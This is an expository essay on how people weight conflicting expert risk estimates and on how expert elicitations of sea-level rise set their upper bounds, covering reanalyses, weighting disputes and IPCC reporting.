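Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, surveyed people about environmental risks and found that when two sources gave different risk figures, people put "inordinate weight" on the higher one, whether it came from government or industry. He suggested that this might explain why the public overreacts to highly publicised risks. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, found the same tendency, particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers gave the higher figure less weight than non-smokers did and were more likely to average the two.

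*Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1991) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The study asked 646 people recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine having to move to one of two areas where pollution caused a disease. For Area A, people saw two studies with different risk figures, such as 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million residents. For Area B, they saw a single known risk, which a computer adjusted until they found the two areas equally attractive. Someone who gave both studies equal weight would settle on 175 cases per million for Area B.

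The table shows the mean answers for that pair of figures. The last column converts each mean into the weight the group as a whole gave the higher figure.

| Figures in the order shown | Were the studies dated? | People | Mean answer | Weight on the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 191 | 62% |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then 240 | Yes, 240 is newer | 94 | 197 | 67% |
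| 240, then 110 | Yes, 110 is newer | 74 | 159 | 38% |

The order of the studies mattered more than which figure was higher. People favoured the second study, especially when they knew it was newer. Averaged across the two orders to remove this effect, the weight on the higher figure was about 54% for undated studies and 53% for dated ones. Neither is clearly different from 50% in samples of this size. For a closer pair of figures, 150 and 200, the weight was about 56%. Taken alone, this study shows at most a slight lean toward the higher risk.

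The typical person hardly leaned toward the higher figure, since the median answers for the wider pair ranged from 175 to 185. A minority raised the means considerably by adopting the highest figure outright. When the undated figure of 240 came second, 13 of the 58 people chose exactly 240. Viscusi and colleagues thought the median answers reassuring, but warned that people at the extremes could strongly influence how society responds to a risk.

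One part of the study approximated a skewed distribution. The researchers told people that studies of lymph cancer put the risk at 130 cases per million on average, and gave them the lowest and highest results. When the results ran from 105 to 135, the mean answer was 130.4. When they ran from 125 to 155, the mean answer was significantly higher, even though the stated average and the width of the range were the same. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that people feared the worst case more than they disliked uncertainty itself. Readers may therefore react to a long upper tail even when a report gives them the mean.

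Answers of this kind reflect preferences as well as beliefs. A person who thought Area A's risk was exactly 175 might still accept a slightly higher known risk in Area B to avoid the uncertainty. The higher figure was also only about twice the lower one, whereas the two camps in the panel of ten differ by a factor of 40. Readers might find an estimate of 40% less believable when the other is 1% than an estimate of 240 when the other is 110.

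### What could explain the difference

The number of estimates is one possible explanation. When people see only two figures, neither is an outlier, because there is no cluster to compare it with. Yaniv and Milyavsky's results also changed with the number of advisers. With two advisers, people's second answers best matched the median of the three opinions (their own and the two advisers'). With four or eight, egocentric trimming was the best match.

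If this explanation is right, the wording of a report could matter as much as its numbers. Readers who see all ten answers can recognise two of them as outliers, but if they learn only that "some experts say 1% and others say 40%", the two figures seem equally well supported. Weighting them equally gives 20.5%, more than twice the panel's mean, and the slight lean in the 1991 study would raise this to about 22%. Summarising a panel as two camps could therefore lead readers to overestimate a risk relative to the mean.

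The weight people give a high estimate may also depend on the subject of the question. Students guessing the date of a treaty in an advice experiment have no reason to prefer an error in one direction, because a wrong guess harms nobody. Someone choosing where to live may prefer overestimating a risk to underestimating it. The difference between smokers and non-smokers is consistent with this, if smokers worry less about risks to their health.

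In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, the economist Trudy Ann Cameron (2002) asked 608 college students to forecast the average temperature in their region for 2011 to 2020, with a best guess and a range. The students then broke a seal in the booklet and read two more forecasts, attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, which varied between versions of the booklet. After reading them, the students gave a new best guess and range.

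On average, Cameron found no "alarmist learning", which she defined as giving the outside forecasts, individually or combined, more than 100% of the weight. This does not directly contradict Viscusi's result, because a student could give most of the outside weight to the warmer forecast without the total exceeding 100%. But it suggests that people do not always overreact when two sources disagree about a hazard.

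Cameron also found that the students relied more on their own first guess when the outside forecasts were further apart. Her model of the new guess can be written as a weighted average:

new guess = [(1 + κd) × own guess + a × government forecast + b × environmental forecast] / (1 + κd + a + b)

Here d is the gap between the two outside forecasts, a and b are the weights people give them, and κ measures how much more people rely on their own opinion as that gap grows. κ was clearly positive. Women gave both outside forecasts more weight than men did.

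If disagreement between experts leads a reader to give her own view more weight, she will stay closer to her original estimate. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and consults two experts who both say 20%. If she gives all three figures equal weight, she ends at 13.7%. Now suppose one expert says 1% and the other 39%, so their average is still 20%, but the disagreement doubles the weight she gives her own view. She ends at 10.5%. A reader who began at 50% would end at 30% when the experts agree and 35% when they disagree.

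Prior opinions could therefore explain much of the difference between Cameron's students and the shoppers in Greensboro. The shoppers had no earlier estimate of Area A's risk because the area was imaginary. Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion use a different process to weigh advice, giving other people's views less weight than their own.

Prior opinions are less likely to explain why people discount outliers at all. *The benefit of additional opinions* (2004) lists discounting dissenters and favouring one's own opinion as separate tendencies. The number of estimates probably matters as well. The experiments differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes. For a real panel, they suggest that readers are most likely to ignore a high minority estimate when it stands apart from a visible majority they already agree with. Readers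 are most likely to give it too much weight when they have no opinion and see only two competing figures.

### Fear and insensitivity to probability

Dread might also draw people toward a high estimate. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that frightening outcomes make people neglect probability and overreact to small risks. In an experiment they describe, people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, so people would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid a risk 99 times larger. When the outcome was instead a $20 loss, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the larger chance.

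Sunstein and Zeckhauser also asked law students what they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. Harvard students given a plain description of the resulting cancer offered an average of $59 to eliminate a risk of one in a million and $241 to eliminate a risk of one in 100,000. When the description called the cancer gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $211 and $250. The groups were small, some with fewer than 20 students, and the researchers did not consider the results conclusive. But as in the shock experiment, the vivid description raised the amount offered to remove the smaller risk and nearly erased the difference between the two amounts.

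This evidence counts against the general claim that people respond too weakly to improbable disasters. If an outcome frightens people enough, they may spend more on a tiny risk than its probability warrants. But the same insensitivity to probability can also make them respond too weakly when the probability is large. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock should be willing to pay far more than $10 to avoid a nearly certain one.

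A frightened reader might respond in much the same way to the panel's median of 1% and its mean of 8.8%. The choice between median and mean would then have little effect on the reader's support for precautions, even though it could reverse the decision of an official who compares costs and expected benefits. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite research in which discussing a low-probability risk increased people's concern, even when most of the discussion was trustworthy reassurance. A report that called a disaster very unlikely could also increase concern.

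Dread may have drawn people's attention to the higher risk estimate in Viscusi's surveys. Neglect of probability does not by itself explain why they favoured it, because a person who ignored probabilities altogether would have no reason to favour an estimate of 240 cases per million over one of 110. The people in Greensboro also noticed small differences in risk, since they chose between areas whose risks differed by a few dozen cases per million.

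Fear also depends on being able to imagine the outcome. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's examples include terrorism, sniper attacks and cancer, which are easy to picture. People may not react the same way to the probability of a disaster that nobody has experienced, which would fit Yudkowsky's suggestion that people underestimate such disasters.

### Climate negotiators at COP21

Officials may treat expert estimates differently than students and shoppers do. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, tested 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

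In face-to-face interviews, the policymakers first assigned probabilities to four ranges of warming by 2100, assuming countries carried out their existing pledges: less than 2 °C, 2 to 3 °C, 3 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C. The researchers then described one specific path for future emissions and showed what 30 climate models predicted for it. The policymakers gave new probabilities for the same ranges, taking that emissions path as given. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the answers.

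About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved toward it, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. Bosetti and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of probabilities as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The average gap between the policymakers' priors and the models was 0.41. After they saw the forecasts, it fell by about a fifth, to 0.32. Their new answers were still closer to their priors, at a distance of 0.21.

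The researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students taking part in a simulated climate negotiation. The published letter gives their number as 140 in the main text and 113 in the methods section. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but ended closer to the models, and 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly. They were less confident in their initial beliefs, with a median of 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the policymakers. Among the policymakers, negotiators ended further from the models than the others.

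This resistance may have been rational. Negotiators may have been reluctant to give answers that conflicted with their country's position. Some policymakers may have doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question and answered accordingly. An early draft of the article said it was rational for people to adopt the forecast unless they were climate scientists or had private information about the models. Bosetti and colleagues were more cautious in the published letter, where they accepted that people who knew of controversies over the forecast could reasonably give more weight to their own views.

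The experiment also does not establish that the policymakers' priors were too low. The gap measure does not show whether someone expected more warming than the models or less, and the article gives the models' probability for each range only as a line in its figures. The policymakers did not assume that things would turn out well. They thought warming of 2 to 3 °C most likely, followed closely by 3 to 4 °C, which matched the outside estimates of 2.7 °C and 3.5 °C in the debate before the conference. Their median probability of staying below 2 °C was only 8%, although the conference went on to adopt a goal of keeping warming well below that level.

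Some policymakers may have anchored on high figures. Policymakers from emerging economies and countries vulnerable to climate change put the probability of warming above 4 °C about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than those from other countries did. Their final estimates were also further from the models' projections than those of policymakers from rich countries who were not negotiators. COP21 therefore provides evidence that officials anchor on their prior estimates, but not that they anchor on low ones.

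### What the three display formats changed

The researchers randomly assigned each policymaker to see the model forecasts in one of three formats. The first was a box that covered the central 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean. The second added a dot for each model outside the box. The third added a dot for every model, so readers could see where the predictions clustered and which models were outliers.

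Compared with the plain box, showing every model made policymakers roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely, depending on the analysis, to move their probability for a given range closer to the models. Showing only the outlying models made almost no difference. If the result holds for expert panels, pointing out the dissenters may not make readers take them more seriously, and readers may need to see the whole distribution.

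The third format brought beliefs about warming closer to the models than the other formats did in every range except above 4 °C. That range matters most to anyone planning for a severe outcome, and the experiment provides no evidence that the format corrected beliefs about it.

The evidence for the third format is also fairly weak. When Bosetti and colleagues measured the overall gap across all four ranges, its advantage was not statistically significant. The formats made no significant difference to the MBA students. Policymakers found all three equally credible and considered the third only slightly more informative than the first.

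The experiment also differs from the example panel in that its 30 models predicted a quantity, while the panel's experts gave the probability of a single event. Readers might respond differently to dots that show probabilities.

### Good news, bad news and the width of a range

A high risk estimate is usually bad news, and some research suggests that people are slower to accept bad news than good. In a 2017 column for The Japan Times, Sunstein describes research by Tali Sharot of University College London in which people were asked questions such as how long they expected to live or how likely they were to get cancer. Good news was more likely than bad news to change their answers.

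Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for this bias among 400 people who help to shape aid programmes and were connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, mostly mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants predicted how much a hypothetical programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment, assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies, including one well above or well below what they had expected, and gave new probabilities.

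Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved with a number k:

new average = old average + k × (study result − old average)

A k of 0 means the person ignored the result, and a k of 1 means the person adopted it completely. Good news raised k by about 0.17 in an analysis that excluded the most extreme values. In an analysis that kept only values between 0 and 1, the increase was about 0.08 and not statistically significant. The median policymaker responded as if the results had been about half a percentage point better than they were. The three groups did not differ significantly in this respect. However, policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes.

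The participants also adjusted too little for the width of confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is, though the shortfall was statistically significant in only one of three tests. A Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, would move less toward an imprecise result than toward a precise one. Precision did have some effect in another part of the study, where participants divided a small amount of real money between programmes and further research. Wide confidence intervals reduced the share they gave to cash payments by 8.4 percentage points. Cameron's students also did not weight their sources strictly by precision.

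Vivalt and Coville simulated how the two biases together would affect someone who had read six studies of a programme. A typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian.

These seemingly modest differences can lead a reader to badly underestimate the chance of a very poor outcome, even if the reader's average is only slightly too optimistic. If both sets of beliefs follow a normal curve, the Bayesian gives the programme a 5% chance of achieving less than about 2.8 points, while the participant gives this a chance of roughly one in 1,000. At the upper end, the participant's optimism and overconfidence nearly cancel out, so both people put the 95th percentile at about 5.4 points.

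The same may or may not happen with estimates of a disaster. The participants judged the benefits of aid programmes, where bad news meant a disappointing result, not a threat to anyone's life. Many also worked in aid, so they may have had reasons to hope the programmes succeeded.

On climate change, the direction of the bias depended on what people already believed. In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* (2016), Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave people unexpected news that warming would probably be smaller or greater than scientists had thought. People who doubted man-made climate change and did not favour an international agreement changed their beliefs after the good news but not after the bad. Strong believers in man-made climate change responded more to the bad news than to the good.

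Both groups more readily accepted news that fitted their existing view, much as Yaniv and Milyavsky's students favoured advice close to their own first answers. A general preference for good news cannot explain both results. If people treat other risks the same way, publishing the two 40% answers from the panel of ten would mainly raise the estimates of readers who were already worried, and the least concerned readers would change their minds the least.

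## Sea-level rise: how a few high estimates set the upper bound

A panel's upper estimate can depend heavily on how analysts calculate it from the individual answers. Two teams analysed one panel's answers about how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. One team put the 95th percentile at 84 cm and the other at 53 cm.

Each expert gave a range for sea-level rise, so a high upper bound for the group could come from a minority of experts with high estimates, from wide ranges given by most of the experts, or from the curve that analysts fitted to the answers.

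### Why researchers ask experts

Ice sheets gain mass from snowfall and lose it through surface melting and discharge, the flow of ice into the ocean. Around Antarctica, floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. If warm seawater thins a shelf until it breaks up, the glaciers flow faster.

These processes are hard to model on a computer. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, note that detailed observations cover only a few decades and that scientists will probably never fully observe conditions at the base of the ice. In the 1990s, satellites recorded rapid changes in Greenland and West Antarctica that models at the time did not reproduce. Each ice sheet may also have thresholds beyond which part of it would retreat irreversibly, but nobody knows exactly where they lie. One proposed mechanism is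 marine ice cliff instability, in which tall coastal ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. Including it can greatly increase a model's projected ice loss, but researchers dispute how much it matters today.

Experts can consider evidence that is hard to build into a model. About 14,500 years ago, for example, the sea rose by 8 to 15 metres at a rate of 2 to 4 cm a year. Bamber and colleagues conclude that at least one ice sheet must have become unstable, although the source and the mechanism are unclear. An expert who knows this may give a wider range than any current model. But the elicitation adds no new knowledge about ice, and the experts may give such episodes too much or too little weight.

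### The 2013 elicitation

The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level projections. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) tried to fill this gap. They approached 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012.

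The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall then used performance weighting, which gives more influence to experts who did well on test questions. They had only four test questions and acknowledged that more would have been better. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time would still have a 24% chance of getting all four right.

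The table shows the pooled answers from 2012, in millimetres of sea-level rise per year. A negative value means the ice sheet is growing.

| Ice sheet | 5% value | 50% value | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 0.66 | 2.44 | 5.97 |
| West Antarctica | 0.19 | 1.56 | 16.94 |
| East Antarctica | −0.84 | 0.22 | 7.58 |

Greenland had the highest median and the lowest 95% value. Most of the upper tail came from West Antarctica. Its 95% value had risen from 10.5 to 16.9 since the 2010 survey, while its central value had hardly changed. Bamber and Aspinall took this as a sign that more experts thought the West Antarctic ice sheet could start to become unstable this century.

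To obtain a total, they fitted a curve to each row of the table and drew random values from the three curves, allowing for some correlation between ice sheets. The combined rate in 2100 had a median of 5.4 mm a year and a 95th percentile of 17.6 mm. They then assumed that the rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in 2010:

total rise = 90 years × (0.9 + rate in 2100) / 2

This gives about 28 cm for the median and 83 cm for the 95th percentile. The published figures are 29 and 84 cm.

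Bamber and Aspinall added the high ends for glaciers (16 cm) and for the expansion of warming seawater (32 cm) to the high end for the ice sheets, for a total of 132 cm. If the three contributions are not perfectly correlated, the chance of exceeding that total is below 5%.

### How the reanalysis reached 117 cm and 53 cm

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, repeated the same steps with different assumptions. They began with the pooled answers, in which the 95% values for both parts of Antarctica were far above the median expert's 95% value and close to the top of the whole set. They attributed this to a few experts who gave very high estimates and also received fairly high weights.

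Next they examined the fitted curves. Bamber and Aspinall had used lognormal curves, which have a long upper tail. Such a curve needs a minimum, m, and nobody had asked the experts for one. On a logarithmic scale measured from the minimum, the median of a lognormal curve lies halfway between the 5% and 95% values. A curve that passes through all three values must therefore satisfy:

(5% value − m) × (95% value − m) = (50% value − m)²

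For West Antarctica, this puts m at about 0.06 mm a year. When de Vries and van de Wal used the exact solution for each ice sheet, the median total stayed at 29 cm, but the 95th percentile rose to 117 cm. Setting all three minimums at −3 mm a year instead lowered the 95th percentile by 47 cm, to 70 cm, but the curves could then no longer pass through every value.

The original curves also seem to have cut off part of the high estimates. Bamber and Aspinall report that their fitted distribution put the 95th percentile for West Antarctica at 11 mm a year, although the experts' pooled value was 16.9 mm. The 84 cm figure may therefore understate the experts' weighted estimates, even if a few high estimates pushed it up. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments*, a separate study of Antarctica, likewise found that the tails of its projections depended heavily on the type of curve used to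 interpret the experts' answers.

The high-end estimate also depends on the assumed correlations between ice sheets. When de Vries and van de Wal assumed that all three ice sheets respond in step, the high-end rate in 2100 rose by more than 5 mm a year, which adds over 22 cm by the end of the century. Assuming that the rate rises slowly at first and faster later would lower the total.

They then tried a different method that gave all the experts equal weight:

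1. For each ice sheet, they fitted one curve to the experts' 5% values, another to their 50% values and a third to their 95% values. These curves describe how the experts differ.
2. They drew one value from each curve, as if questioning a new expert from the same community.
3. They converted the draws into a distribution of total sea-level rise by 2100.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the median result at each percentile.

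The typical 95th percentile was 53 cm, and the middle half of the results ran from 38 to 77 cm. The typical median was 35 cm, higher than the original 29 cm. Dropping the highest and lowest answers changed the typical 95th percentile by only 1 cm.

| Treatment of the 2012 answers | 95th percentile by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Performance weights, original curves | 84 cm |
| Performance weights, curves through all three pooled values | 117 cm |
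| Performance weights, minimum set at −3 mm a year | 70 cm |
| Equal weights, median across simulated experts | 53 cm |

Unlike the other three figures, the 53 cm is a typical expert's upper limit, so about half the simulated experts would set theirs higher. It does not mean that the panel as a whole gives the sea a 5% chance of rising further. In the earlier flood example, eight experts put their 95th percentile at 1.5 metres and two put theirs at 5 metres. The median of the ten is 1.5 metres, but averaging the experts' probabilities gives at least a 14% chance of a flood higher than that. Because the 53 cm is a median, removing outliers barely changes it.

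### The reply and the response

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) began *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* by correcting De Vries and van de Wal, who had written that the weights took account of how the experts rated their own expertise. The survey collected such ratings, but the weights came only from the test questions. Resources' *quantifying uncertainty on thin ice* reproduces a chart from the 2013 study that includes a self-weighted result for comparison, which may explain the confusion. The correction does not change any of the recalculated figures, because De Vries and van de Wal had calculated the 117 cm and 70 cm from the published pooled values, and the 53 cm from the experts' individual answers with equal weights.

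The main objection was that the equal-weight method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities, which made a 2.2-metre wall look safe in the flood example. Bamber and colleagues tested percentile averaging on 33 expert panels, using questions with known answers. For 18 of the panels, a standard statistical test rejected the combined ranges at the 5% level because they fitted the true values so poorly.

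This objection is only partly right. De Vries and van de Wal reported a median across simulated experts, and in a skewed panel the median lies below the average. The test results therefore apply to a related method, not exactly to theirs. But taking a median of percentiles also fails to preserve the panel's probabilities, and it is even less sensitive to a minority of high estimates than an average is. De Vries and van de Wal had no comparable evidence that their method performs well.

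De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary*, conceded that "consensus distribution" was a poor name for their curves, which show disagreement. They also raised three other points.

- **Few experts counted.** Only five of the 13 experts had received more than a negligible weight, and some had received none. Bamber and Aspinall had not discussed this. The criticism stands, although excluding experts who do badly on the test is how the method is supposed to work. With so few experts, one or two changes of mind could account for much of West Antarctica's higher 95% value in 2012.

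- **The pooled figures could not be reproduced.** De Vries and van de Wal could not recover even the equal-weight results from the published answers. They had expected those results to be simple averages of the experts' values. Bamber and colleagues average the experts' whole distributions, which generally gives different percentiles, so this mismatch is probably not a sign of faulty data.

- **The experts had answered a different question.** Bamber and Aspinall asked about the rate of rise from each ice sheet in 2100 and published a total for the whole century. Asking the experts for that total as well would have provided a check on all the steps in between. This is the strongest of the three points, and the reply did not address it.

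The reply makes a good case for performance weighting, which has outperformed equal weighting on test questions from dozens of panels. But those tests cover only the pooling of answers, and the later steps (the choice of curve, the correlations and the straight-line path) moved the upper bound by tens of centimetres. De Vries and van de Wal were therefore right that 84 cm was much less certain than it looked. Their own 53 cm is a weaker candidate for a planner's upper bound, because it leaves out most of what the high minority believed.

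### The 2019 elicitation

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues removed some of these weaknesses in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). In 2018 they held two-day workshops in Washington and near London, with 22 experts in all. The experts estimated snow accumulation, surface runoff and discharge for each ice sheet in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under two fixed warming paths that reached 2 °C and 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. They gave their answers as cumulative contributions to sea level, so the analysts no longer had to convert a rate into a total.

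The experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered privately. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did.

They also judged how likely extreme outcomes were to occur together. For example, they estimated the chance that Greenland's runoff would exceed its 95% value if its discharge had exceeded its own. That chance would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but a very warm Greenland could push up both. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses the same elicitation to warn that analysts who ignore such links can underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

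The table gives the main results for 2100. The totals include glaciers, the expansion of seawater and changes in water stored on land.

| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 95th percentile | Total, median | Total, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 126 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 238 cm |

On the 5 °C path, the experts' pooled distribution gives about a 10% chance of more than 2 metres of total sea-level rise. Most of the extreme outcomes come from Antarctica. Greenland supplies 49% of the average ice-sheet contribution but only 30% in the highest tenth of outcomes, where West Antarctica alone supplies about half.

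The figures are not directly comparable with those from 2013, when the experts assumed warming of about 3.5 °C. Bamber and colleagues nevertheless concluded that experts now expected a stronger response to a given amount of warming, with a wider range. They thought the high values probably reflected new research on past warm periods, growing losses from Greenland and the idea of ice cliff instability. The first continental model to include that instability projected that Antarctica would add 105 cm to sea level by 2100. In 2021, three years after the workshops, newer simulations by the same developers gave a 95th percentile of 60 cm. The experts' upper bound may therefore partly reflect an estimate that the developers later lowered.

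### Whether the weights made the difference

The new study had 16 test questions, up from four in the earlier one. In the supplement to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues give an example question from the earlier test, about how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/2010. An expert can answer this question well and still misjudge the collapse of an ice shelf.

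Eight experts passed the new test, six from the Washington workshop and two from the one near London. Two of the eight together held 58% of the weight. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights, a common measure of such concentration, gives the equivalent of about five equally weighted experts, so the larger panel did not remove the concern about small numbers.

Dividing the weight differently among the eight experts changed the upper bound surprisingly little. Their 95th percentile for the ice sheets at 5 °C was 170 cm with performance weights and 179 cm with equal weights. (Both figures leave out about 8 cm for the continuation of existing losses, which the published 178 cm includes.) If one or two heavily weighted experts had been responsible for the high tail, equal weights should have lowered it.

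Equal weighting also raised the upper bound when the comparison included experts who had failed the test. In a version that treated the ice sheets and processes as independent, the 95th percentile was 177 cm for an equal-weight pool of 20 experts and 130 cm for the two best performers. An earlier pilot with nine experts, for 3 °C of warming, also assumed independence. Its 95th percentile was 112 cm with equal weights and 72 cm with performance weights.

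These comparisons help explain the dispute over the 2013 data. Weighting experts equally does not necessarily produce a low upper bound if analysts average whole distributions. The fall from 84 to 53 cm probably came mostly from taking medians across experts, although the panels and questions differed too much to be certain. Performance weighting gave the high estimates less influence in the pilot, but apparently gave them more in 2013.

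### Combining the experts with ice-sheet models

In *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (2024), Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues combined the 2019 elicitation with computer models. They started from four projections that the IPCC had used. Two came from groups of ice-sheet models, one from a single Antarctic model that includes ice cliff instability, and one from the elicitation.

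Grandey and colleagues assumed that the groups of models are reliable for the most likely outcomes but miss some poorly understood processes that could cause extreme ones. Between the 17th and 83rd percentiles, their combined projection therefore equals the average of the two model-based projections. Beyond those percentiles, it moves gradually toward the most extreme of the four:

combined value = w × model average + (1 − w) × most extreme projection

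The weight w falls linearly from 1 at the 83rd percentile to 0 at the 100th, and is about 0.29 at the 95th. If the highest of the four projections were 1 metre higher at the 95th percentile, the combined value would increase by about 0.7 metres, compared with about 0.3 metres for the same increase in the model average. One projection can therefore determine most of the upper bound, much as the highest expert estimate does in the enveloping method.

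Under high emissions, the projected rise by 2100 is 0.5 to 1.9 metres (5th to 95th percentiles), with a median of 0.8 metres. Under low emissions, the range is 0.3 to 1.0 metres. Grandey and colleagues suggest using 1.9 metres as the basis for an unlikely but possible high-end scenario, for planners who can tolerate little risk.

The method keeps much of the experts' extreme tail but drops their view of moderately high outcomes. The 95th percentiles of the 2019 elicitation and the combined projection differ by only about a fifth. But in the elicitation, total rise at 5 °C had a 17% chance of exceeding 1.74 metres. In the combined projection for high emissions, which involves roughly similar warming, the level with a 17% chance of being exceeded is only 0.9 metres. The chance of more than 1 metre is about 50% according to the experts and 16% in the combined projection, so a planner deciding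 whether to prepare for a 1-metre rise would reach very different conclusions depending on which one they used.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one trusts the models for ordinary outcomes. Grandey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a judgement and recommend publishing the separate projections alongside the combined one. Across the four projections, the chance of exceeding 1 metre ranges from 2% to 51%. Grandey and colleagues wanted to use different projections for the centre and the tails, so they averaged percentiles, a practice that Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke had criticised.

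### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), the closest thing to a newer elicitation, put the 2019 questions to five simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. When the researchers added observations made after 2018, the panel's medians fell by about 20%, and its 95th percentile for 2300 on the 5 °C path fell by 13%. The researchers do not claim that a fall of this size is correct. The observations covered only two to five years and were close to the trend of 2000 to 2010. The simulated experts also share the same training, so their answers cannot show how much independent experts would now disagree.

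New ice-sheet models still give a much lower upper range for Antarctica than the experts did in the 2019 elicitation, where the 95th percentile for West Antarctica alone was 93 cm. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, a 2025 review, cites model results for high emissions that range from a 7.6 cm fall in sea level to a 30 cm rise by 2100. *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss* (Lin, 2026) describes a study that kept only simulations consistent with satellite measurements since 2002 and got a high end of about 25 cm.

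The gap does not prove that the experts were too pessimistic. Lin notes that current simulations leave out how ice cracks and how water moves beneath the ice sheet, among other processes. Adding a missing process can greatly change the projection for an individual glacier. UC Irvine (2026) reports a new model of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica that allows warm, pressurised seawater to reach a larger area beneath the ice. It projects up to 3 cm of sea-level rise from the glacier by 2100, twice the previous estimates. But an extra centimetre or two from one glacier is far too little to close the gap.

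Observations may not soon show whether the highest estimates for 2100 are right. *Antarctica offers 30 years of predictability in sea-level rise* (Jones, 2026) describes a study led by Felicity McCormack that combined projections from several ice-sheet models. According to ICCI's *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (2026), the current rate of Antarctic ice loss strongly predicts the continent's contribution to sea-level rise until about 2055, whether emissions are high or low. After that, instabilities could speed up the loss, and the projections become much less certain. Several more decades of moderate ice loss would therefore be only weak evidence against those estimates.

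## Sea-level rise: what assessments and planners did with the high estimates

Most coastal planners get their figures from IPCC reports, or from national and local guidance based on them, and never see an expert panel's answers. A high estimate can therefore drop out when the IPCC writes its summary, when officials turn that summary into guidance, or when a planner picks a number for a sea wall.

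### How three IPCC reports treated rapid ice loss

The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. The IPCC labelled these figures a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". They assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003. If the flow increased in proportion to global temperature change, the upper ends of the projected ranges would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher. The IPCC said that larger values were possible, but that scientists understood the process too poorly to give a likelihood or an upper bound.

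According to the chapter summary in IPCC (2007), each scenario's range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results. Under the highest emissions, the sea therefore had a 5% chance of rising more than 0.59 metres, but only if the ice did not speed up. A reader could easily miss that condition and take 5% as the total chance. If, for example, there was a 20% chance that the ice would speed up, and a 60% chance of passing 0.59 metres in that case, the total chance would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%.

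*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options open to the IPCC's writers. They could use the existing ice-sheet models and add caveats, present several simpler estimates side by side, call their figures a probable lower bound, or leave out future changes in ice flow. They chose the last option, partly because the simpler estimates were new and had not yet passed peer review. Several of the writers later said in interviews that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Soon after the decision, individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres of sea-level rise.

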